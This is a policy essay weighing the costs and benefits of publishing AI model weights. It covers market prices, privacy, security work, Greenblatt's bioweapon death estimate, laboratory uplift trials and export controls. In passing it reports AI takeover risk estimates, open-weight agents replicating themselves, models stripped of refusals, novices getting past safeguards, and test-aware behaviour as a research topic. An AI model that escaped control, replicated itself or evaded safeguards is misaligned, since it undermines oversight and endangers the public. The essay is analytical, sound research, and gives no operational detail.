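Brooks argues that if frontier models become critical technology, as their developers predict, and open models always lag behind, every business and public agency will depend on a handful of firms for systems it cannot inspect or change. He calls this "digital feudalism". He adds that precautionary rules burden open developers more, because they cannot satisfy a licensing or liability rule by monitoring their customers, as closed developers can.

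Brooks would therefore permit open models by default and restrict one only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Others, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA, can block some of the harm. He would accept a rule requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes, and write down their reasons.

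His premise about concentration is sound. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier systems are increasingly concentrated in a few organisations and that the most capable ones are the least transparent. His assessment of the risks is less accurate now. He wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but by the following summer K3 had broken through a simulated company network on its own.

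The burden of proof Brooks proposes also fits poorly with releasing weights, because nobody can reverse a release, whereas a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. He could fairly answer that dependence on a few suppliers is hard to reverse too. It therefore matters how much of the independence and other benefits the companies promise comes from letting anyone download the weights.

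### Lower prices

When a developer publishes weights, any company can host the model and compete on price. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models on the marketplace OpenRouter cost about 84% less per token than closed ones, yet closed models still handled 80% of the tokens.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which customers had chosen a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. If all those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings would have been $24.8 billion in 2025.

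The companies' supporters should use this figure carefully. It is scaled up from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market, and other ways of scaling up give $20 billion to $48 billion. More importantly, the figure measures savings that customers turned down. Some may not have known they could save, but others were presumably paying for reliability or to avoid the trouble of switching. Nagle and Yue estimate that the value customers were actually getting from open models was far smaller, between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

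Publishing a model's weights does not always make it cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running one large set of benchmarks on different models. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, less than Fable 5 at $5,631 or GPT-5.6 Sol at $3,443. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $712, but the closed Grok 4.5 cost less, at $640.

### How quickly customers switched

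Customers moved towards open models much faster in 2026. Open-weight models processed 11% of the tokens on Vercel's AI gateway in April and 29% in June, according to the company's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, puts the share at 56% in August, when the average price per token fell by 23.2%. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports a similar rise from a lower starting point, based on figures from the data company Databricks.

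| Source of the data | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Taboga) | tokens that did not go to closed models from the four leading US laboratories | 38% in January 2026 | 77% in July 2026 |
| Vercel (Vercel, Kitson) | tokens that went to open-weight models | 11% in April 2026 | 56% in August 2026 |
| Databricks (Blake) | companies' tokens that went to open-weight models | 7.3% in July 2026 | 30.9% in November 2026 |

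The measures differ too much to average. The OpenRouter row, for example, includes closed models from smaller companies. Token shares also overstate the change in spending. In June, open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens but under 4% of the spending, so a closed token cost roughly ten times as much as an open one. Customers seem to be sending bulk work to open models and keeping closed ones for tasks where quality matters more. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found the same division on OpenRouter.

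凤凰网科技, relaying the Financial Times, reports that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. The dating company Tinder expected in January to spend $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million. It now sends some of its users' requests to open-weight models. But in August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were "far from the norm" in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

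Almost all of this is hosted use. A company that buys tokens through OpenRouter or Vercel doesn't handle the weights itself. It benefits because several hosts have them and compete. A developer could arrange that without a public release by licensing a model to ten or twenty hosts that monitor their customers. Competition would probably be weaker, since the developer could set terms that keep prices up, and each extra host is another place the weights might leak from. But most of the measured price benefit would still be possible.

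### Does publishing weights spread power?

Cheap models do not necessarily end the dominance of large companies. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are one part of it. Customers also need things that publishing weights does not provide: software that manages the model, connections to search and other tools, enough chips for quick responses, and a supplier who is liable if something goes wrong.

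The figures fit his view. Closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled nearly forty times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025, even though their share fell from 64% to 23%. When K3 came out, the largest stock losses Taboga records were at two other Chinese developers, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), down 35%, and MiniMax, down 17%, while Alphabet lost 6.5%. Other news also moved prices at the time, so this is only suggestive, but investors seem to have thought K3 mainly threatened companies with little to sell besides a model.

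Open weights give a model's developer less control over it. Some of that power passes to the cloud companies and Nvidia, because users who have their own copy of the model still rent the computers to run it. This may be why those companies signed the letter.

### Confidential data

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to trust anyone else with patient records. Brooks contrasts this technical guarantee with a provider's promise of confidentiality, which the customer cannot check.

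Some open models are good enough for demanding medical work. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. GLM-5 completed the evaluation for $2.07, and no cheaper model did better. A group of cautious open models made serious errors in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, compared with about 21% for the more decisive closed models, but the cautious models also committed to a decision less often.

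Hosted fine-tuning cannot meet this need. A developer could install a closed model on a hospital's own hardware under contract, but the weights would then be stored at the hospital, and few developers would offer this to a small clinic. However, some regulated customers care more about having a supplier they can sue, and Taboga points out that a downloaded file does not come with one.

Privacy is therefore a strong reason to have open-weight models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable model. Summarising patients' notes doesn't require a model that can break into a network. A hospital could use one several steps behind the frontier, and many of those are already public.

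### Security work

The best evidence for the companies' claim about defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face a week before their letter. Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands, to work out what the intruding agents had done. It first tried commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log in-house, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

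Providers can solve part of this problem without publishing weights by approving security teams in advance and relaxing their filters for them, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This helps little if a company has not applied before it discovers an attack, and it would not have kept the passwords in-house. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready on their own machines, while stressing that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures".

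Cost matters to defenders as well. On a benchmark of cyber threat intelligence, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that GLM-5.3-flash matched the strongest closed models for less than a tenth of the price, provided it had enough turns to finish. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that the comparison should also include the cost of checking the model's output, which can make a cheap model expensive to use.

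In a hypothetical example, a closed model produces 100 reports of possible software flaws for $1,000, and 50 are real. An open model produces 100 reports for $100, and 20 are real. If checking each report takes $50 worth of a person's time, the closed model costs $6,000 in total, or $120 per real flaw, and the open one costs $5,100, or $255 per real flaw. The open model would still be the right choice for a firm that isn't allowed to send its code to anyone else.

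The companies' argument requires that open weights help defenders more than attackers, and none of this shows that they do. Amodei doubts it, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly from widely available materials while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. In software the balance is less clear, though the slow repairs after Claude Mythos Preview support his view. The companies offer no measurements and rely instead on the history of open-source software, where public code let many people find and fix faults. The analogy is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

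### Safety research

Access to a model's weights lets researchers study it in ways they can't through a chat window. They can trace how it arrives at an answer, alter its internals or retrain it to see which safeguards survive. Anyone can also download the 21 open-weight models that the University of Waterloo tested and repeat the tests to check the results.

Supervised access in a sandbox could provide some of the benefits of open weights. Anthropic, which publishes no weights for its main models, has worked with an outside company, AE Studio, on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. But the developer chooses who gets access and can withdraw it from a team whose findings it dislikes. Having an independent body grant access would reduce this problem, but a student without a track record would probably still be refused.

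Much research, including the filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, also works well on older or smaller models. The argument for publishing a frontier model's weights therefore has to rest on research that requires such a model, such as studying whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

### Adapting a model

People adapt open models on a large scale. In August 2025, Brooks counted more than 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, although such totals include trivial variations and models modified to remove refusals.

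Hosted fine-tuning is usually enough for a company that wants a model to learn its product names or report style. But the developer of a hosted model decides which ways of adapting it are available, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes. A customer with the weights can compress the model to run on a phone or in a factory with no internet connection, or train it in a way the developer didn't think of. Cybersecurity defenders, for example, may want to train a model on attack code, which a provider's rules might forbid.

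Some customers also worry that a supplier will learn their business. An executive at the software company SmartBear told Kulp that open models appealed partly because they avoided the risk of an AI laboratory launching a competing product.

### Independence from a supplier or a government

Users of a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models. Security researchers, along with leaders from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, protested that this harmed efforts to protect the internet, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). A company abroad that had built its defences on those models could do nothing about the order, but it could have kept using GLM-5.2 if it had downloaded the weights.

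Downloadable weights have no real substitute for users who want independence from a provider. Hosted fine-tuning and supervised research access both depend on a provider's continued permission, and the provider depends on its government. But owning a copy gives only partial independence. The owner gets no improvements unless the developer keeps publishing, and still needs chips, nearly all of which come from a single manufacturer in Taiwan. A model that never changes may be enough for a hospital, but it will not be enough for long for a security team whose attackers have newer models.

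### If American companies withhold their weights

The fear of losing customers to Chinese models recurs in the debate, though the companies' letter never mentions China. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) warned that customers at home and abroad were adopting Chinese models as a "good enough" alternative. He named Airbnb's chatbot, which uses Qwen, and the coding company Cursor, which built an agent on Kimi. He wanted to bar government contractors from using Chinese models and to support American open models in their place.

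The argument is that if American companies withhold weights, users will take Chinese ones, and the United States will lose influence over the technology that others build on. Withholding American weights would also prevent little harm, because criminals can use the Chinese ones too.

The evidence for the first part is good. DeepSeek alone handled 22.6% of Vercel's tokens in June. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish weights, but The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, observed in late 2025 that US laboratories tended to release smaller models under stricter licences and had less impact as a result. However, these customers mostly want a cheap model that is good enough. An American company could compete for AT&T's bulk work with a model well behind the frontier, so the loss of customers is a reason to publish good ordinary models but little reason to publish the best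 one.

By the marginal-risk standard, the second part holds only once an equally capable Chinese model is public. Until then, withholding the weights keeps the ability away from attackers. For hacking, that delay is the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated. A developer that published a frontier model because others would eventually do so would give up that delay. It would also give the weights to Chinese laboratories, which proponents of the geopolitical argument presumably don't want.

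How soon others catch up can also change. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The accusation is contested, but if it is right, American closed models are helping Chinese developers keep up, and better protection of those models would lengthen the lag. Taboga doubts that copying answers is enough for long tasks, because the copy never learns to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of departing from the original's path at each step, it will depart at least once in about 87% of 200-step tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

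Chinese developers also make their own decisions about risk. Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and DeepSeek wrote down conditions under which it would keep weights private. If American companies treat release as inevitable, they give those developers less reason to take such precautions.

Wide adoption does not show that a particular release is safe. AT&T's choice of open models is evidence that they save the company money, but those savings don't reflect any harm criminals do with the same models. Amodei and Brooks disagree about nearly everything else here, but both would accept testing before release. Those tests would have to examine the specific model the developer plans to publish.

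## Ryan Greenblatt's estimate: bioweapon deaths against safety research

Amodei's doubts about open weights are strongest in biology, but he put no figure on the danger. A year earlier, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation (Greenblatt, 2025, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*). He still thought that releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

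"In expectation" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. In most years such models would cause no epidemic, but in a rare year they might contribute to one that kills millions.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and warned that it might significantly help people with only an undergraduate science degree to make bioweapons. Greenblatt, writing soon afterward, thought other companies had similar models or soon would, and asked what would happen if one of those models became open-weight.

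### How a small probability becomes 100,000 deaths

The calculation multiplies two numbers:

expected extra deaths per year = increase in the yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

For the deaths, Greenblatt uses COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%", or a tenth of a percentage point. Exactly 0.1% gives

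0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000

which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000 with the same death toll, the chance would have to rise by 0.33 percentage points, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. If the increase stays at 0.1 points, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Values in between also work, such as 0.2 points and 50 million deaths.

He doesn't say which of these he had in mind. A higher average death toll seems more likely, because he stresses that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the risk. Suppose nine in ten of these pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million. The average would be 97 million, although the typical pandemic would be no worse than COVID-19. He also fears that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. Still, his stated inputs account for only a little over 30,000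 deaths, and the rest depends on his unexplained judgement about rare cases.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post wrote that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population, that is 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%.

The estimate compares a world with such open-weight models to a world without them in which closed models have good safeguards. A second model of the same ability would add far fewer deaths than the first, so the estimate does not apply to every release. Greenblatt tentatively supported OpenAI's release of gpt-oss that August, though he guessed that it would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation, and more if no other company were publishing weights.

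### Deaths in money, and the ordinary benefits

Greenblatt values each life lost at between $1 million and $10 million, which includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic. That gives a yearly cost of

100,000 × $1 million = $100 billion
100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion

With 30,000 deaths, the range would be $30 billion to $300 billion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth $100 billion or more. To be worth that much, they would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% above what the same model would add as a closed service.

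The market figures mostly support him. Even Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what customers could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models was $48 billion. That figure excludes the value of privacy and independence, but it covers open models of every kind, and customers could still get most of the savings if developers withheld only the few models that could help with a bioweapon. The comparison is close only with the lower death toll and the lowest value per life.

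### Why he would accept the deaths

Greenblatt's case for release depends on a much larger danger, an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and people lose their influence over the future. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%. Averaging over possible outcomes, he expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive.

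Greenblatt thinks open weights reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies. Open models also show the public what AI can do, which he thinks would help against other dangers too, such as a coup by people using AI.

He doesn't calculate how large the reduction would have to be, but his numbers allow it:

100,000 ÷ 1,640,000,000 ≈ 0.00006

A year of open weights would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the expected deaths from AI by about one part in 16,000. Greenblatt therefore does not consider 100,000 deaths a year enough to rule out open weights. His conclusion is almost impossible to check, because no study could detect such a small reduction.

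If open weights instead raised the larger danger by one part in 16,000, the expected deaths from releasing them would double. Greenblatt suggests this could happen because outsiders might use the models to speed up AI progress in general. The result also depends heavily on his pessimism. If the expected deaths from AI were a thousandth of his figure, open weights would have to prevent 6% of them to break even, which is much harder to believe.

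Greenblatt says the benefits would shrink if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. If he expected companies and governments to handle future risks competently, he probably wouldn't think the deaths worth accepting.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases either. He calls them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thinks campaigners can achieve more on other issues. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against the releases, partly because open models are popular and opposing them would lose political support. He would rather these people press companies to test properly, be honest about the dangers and keep their existing safety promises. Someone could accept his estimate without accepting this political advice.

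### The abilities that would change his mind

Greenblatt expects to oppose open weights once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can replicate and adapt on their own. Either ability would increase the danger of takeover, which he hopes open weights will reduce. He is less sure about models that greatly speed up research into new bioweapons, as opposed to helping amateurs make known ones, but thinks releasing them would probably be harmful too. He would also object to a release that revealed important training methods to competitors who did not already know them.

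Replication is the ability with the most evidence from open-weight models. Palisade's Qwen agents copied themselves only onto easy targets, so they have probably not crossed Greenblatt's threshold, though it looks much nearer than it did in 2025.

Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would not want to publish models this capable, so campaigners did not need to focus on preventing it. He acknowledged that commercial motives, like those of the cloud and chip companies that signed the July 2026 letter, might lead a company to publish anyway.

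### Answering questions about biology

The estimate assumes that the models actually help amateurs. When Greenblatt made it, the main public evidence was test scores. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used skilfully, had already passed the danger thresholds in companies' safety policies.

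*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Its results later cast doubt on OpenAI's rating of o3. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

The models raised accuracy from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, those without scored 5.1%, and experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of novices with models reported no difficulty getting past safeguards.

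The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them to their full ability. The models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues think this was because both groups had received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding the right information. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals also affected the virology task, so its result is weak evidence.

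### Succeeding in a laboratory

Making a weapon takes more than correct answers, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about the gap between test results and an estimate of real-world risk. The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial run in summer 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

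Participants attempted five tasks that together model virus production. Three of these tasks formed the core of the work. Nobody taught participants how to do the tasks, and the staff judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| | Question trial (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Measure | share of answers that were correct | share of people who completed all three core tasks |
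| Internet only | about 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Internet and models | just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models therefore made no measurable difference to the main result, but they may have helped with parts of the work. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

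The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the materials and set the tasks separately, so the full job would be harder. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks or get help from a friend.

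Some of the failures were due to the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, which began with planning at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 with a workable plan but only 21% of the 56. Hands-on skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

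The 29 may have been the more capable participants, in which case better advice would not have brought everyone else up to 41%. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience was never much protection. They say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The low success rates in the trial, however, suggest that even basic skills are hard to learn alone in eight weeks.

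The trial used closed models, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind, so by mid-2026 people could probably download something about as helpful. The trial's result is therefore a fair guide to the first open-weight models at that level, but a poor guide to later ones.

Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices, because they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked and are better able to spot bad advice. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. The company blocked the chats (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*), which it could not have done if the scientists had been running an open-weight model themselves.

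### Other estimates of the death toll

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk into more steps. He estimates how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would try each year, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. He considers only attacks by individuals and very small groups.

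A model crosses Greenblatt's danger threshold if, in a controlled trial, it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If a model crossed it and nobody took precautions, he estimates there would be 12,000 extra deaths a year, a loss valued at about $100 billion.

Active Site's trial, which Righetti helped to run, did not find an effect that large. But it could not quite rule one out, because the upper end of its margin of error for the core tasks is a success rate of about 17% with models, compared with 6.6% without.

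Two surveys asked specialists for probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was five times as high if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025.

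The institute later asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial. Their median guess was that 27% of the people with models would succeed, but only 5.2% did, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Virologists made the least accurate guess, at 40%. After learning the result, the group lowered its median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

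| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without the AI ability | Yearly chance with it | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | pandemic like COVID-19 | not given | higher by somewhat over 0.1 points | about 100,000 |
| Righetti | epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Reviewers of Righetti's report | the same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Experts surveyed by Forecasting Research Institute | human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | not given |
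| Parry and colleagues, if models raised laboratory success from 5% to 25% | human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | not given |

The other estimates of the increase in probability are larger than Greenblatt's because they count much smaller epidemics. The surveyed experts' increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 100,000 expected deaths only if the average epidemic killed 8.3 million people. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would mean 30,000.

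The gap between Righetti's and Greenblatt's estimates is also smaller than it looks. Righetti estimates 14,000 deaths a year with AI help and subtracts the 2,000 he estimates without it. The 14,000 is the median of many simulations, and one in twenty gave more than 305,000, which pulls the average above 20,000. Greenblatt's 100,000 is still at the high end, and the laboratory trial suggests it is too high for 2025 models, but it could be about right for more capable ones.

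### Objections to the sum

No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so every number in the table is partly a guess. One commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that terrorists could already do far more damage than they do, using simple means, which suggests that few of them want to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

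Some critics suspect a commercial motive behind such figures, because closed AI companies gain if people believe that open weights are deadly. The laboratory trial partly counters this suspicion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund it, yet the trial's main result made the danger look smaller.

The benefit to safety research is even less certain than the number of deaths, since nobody has tried to measure it. One commenter looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models and found very little. Researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, which developers could publish while withholding larger ones. Another commenter replied that people do use 70-billion-parameter models and would move to bigger ones.

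Even if the calculation is right, it is doubtful that one company should act on it. A pandemic would kill people in countries that had no say in the release and may gain little from it. A company could reply that withholding the weights also endangers everyone by slowing safety research. But no one has measured how much a release would help that research, and a company that expects to profit from the release is badly placed to judge.

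Greenblatt largely agrees. He says such a release would be "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision. None of the releases described in earlier sections met that condition. He also considers it unacceptable to publish such a model without serious testing and precautions. Few developers test as thoroughly as RAND's reviewers recommend, so few could use his argument to defend their releases.

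### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen each order for known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Greenblatt thinks much better screening, with serious identity checks, could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs. He also wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses would cut the risk to a half or a third.

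Suppose screening removed 60% of the expected deaths and filtering halved what was left:

100,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20,000

At the dollar values he puts on a life, the yearly cost would fall to between $20 billion and $200 billion. The benefits to safety research would hardly change, so the case for release would be much stronger. If the starting figure were 30,000 deaths instead, the same precautions would reduce it to 6,000.

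The surveyed experts also expected precautions to remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% without AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, 1.25% with it, and 0.4% if governments and companies then took precautions. But the precautions in the Forecasting Research Institute's question included keeping the weights of frontier models closed and protecting those models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, as well as screening orders, so the answer doesn't show how much screening would achieve if the weights were public.

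Screening may also become less effective as models improve. Righetti lists helping people evade screening among the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Greenblatt doesn't expect screening to remove most of the risk once AI can help design new weapons. Gounder still saw gaps in the screening system in September 2026.

This makes the timing of a release important. If screening would prevent 60% of the deaths, then by Greenblatt's estimate, publishing the weights before the gaps in screening are closed would lead to 60,000 deaths a year that a delay could have prevented. Someone who accepts his whole argument therefore still has a strong reason to want screening first, unless they think the safety research is too urgent to wait.

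## Export controls and AI laws applied to published weights

Governments are the most likely candidates for the outside decision-maker Greenblatt wants. They can require a developer to test a model, delay its release or keep it private. By December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China had all begun to regulate powerful AI models, but none had a clear rule on when a developer may publish the weights.

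### Where a government can intervene

| Point of intervention | What a government can require | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | notice of large training runs, filtered data, secure storage of the weights | developers abroad, and those below the size threshold |
| Publication | tests, a waiting period or a licence | developers abroad, and anyone who leaks the weights |
| Download site | removal of a model, checks on who downloads it | people who already have a copy or can get one elsewhere |
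| Company renting out servers | identity checks, cutting off customers who do harm | people with their own hardware, and customers of lax hosts abroad |
| The misuser | punishment | anyone the police cannot find or reach |

Once a company publishes a model's weights, a regulator has to find everyone who has a copy instead of controlling only that company. Punishing misuse needs little new law, because hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes in most countries. But punishment comes after the harm, and it does little to deter a foreign state or somebody who expects to die in the attack.

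Control fades more slowly for very large models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Companies that rent out servers are an obvious chokepoint for Kimi K3, but a model that runs on a gaming PC may have none.

### What American export rules leave out

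The main US export rules for commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover software and technical information as well as goods, but they generally exclude anything "published", which means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing, so an American company can put weights on Hugging Face, and people in almost any country can download them, without an export licence.

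The government could narrow this exclusion. BIS still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled certain files posted online for 3D-printing guns. It could write a similar exception for weights, though it would struggle to enforce one. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and suggests choosing how to release each model based on its risks.

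In July 2024 another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA assessed their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict weights if the risk became too high. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is the kind of monitoring NTIA recommended, but the US government has published no threshold that would trigger action.

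The Biden administration took a similar approach in January 2025 with a rule that would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, presumably because controlling them would achieve little. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

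### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export", so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, it switched both models off for everybody.

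According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction on 30 June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, and argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

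The order stretched the idea of an export, because users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. It still took effect the same evening, because a single American company ran the models and could switch them off.

An order of this kind would have achieved nothing against GLM-5.2 after its release. Z.AI is in China and cannot disable other people's copies. The weights are also already abroad, so there is no export left to prevent. The closest BIS could come is to forbid an American developer to publish weights it still holds privately. BIS may have that power, because the exclusion for published information does not cover unpublished weights, but using it would raise a serious free speech question.

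### Washington's review of new models

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the earlier order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack ability. A model that scores above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can submit it for voluntary review before release.

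Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett in August that the White House's frontier model review leaves out open-weight models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). Hess describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies, so it is unclear whether Chinese models are also exempt (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, and Conner writes that outsiders could not establish which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

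"Voluntary" also overstates how free companies are to refuse. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. After the Anthropic order, a company could reasonably expect trouble if it refused such a request.

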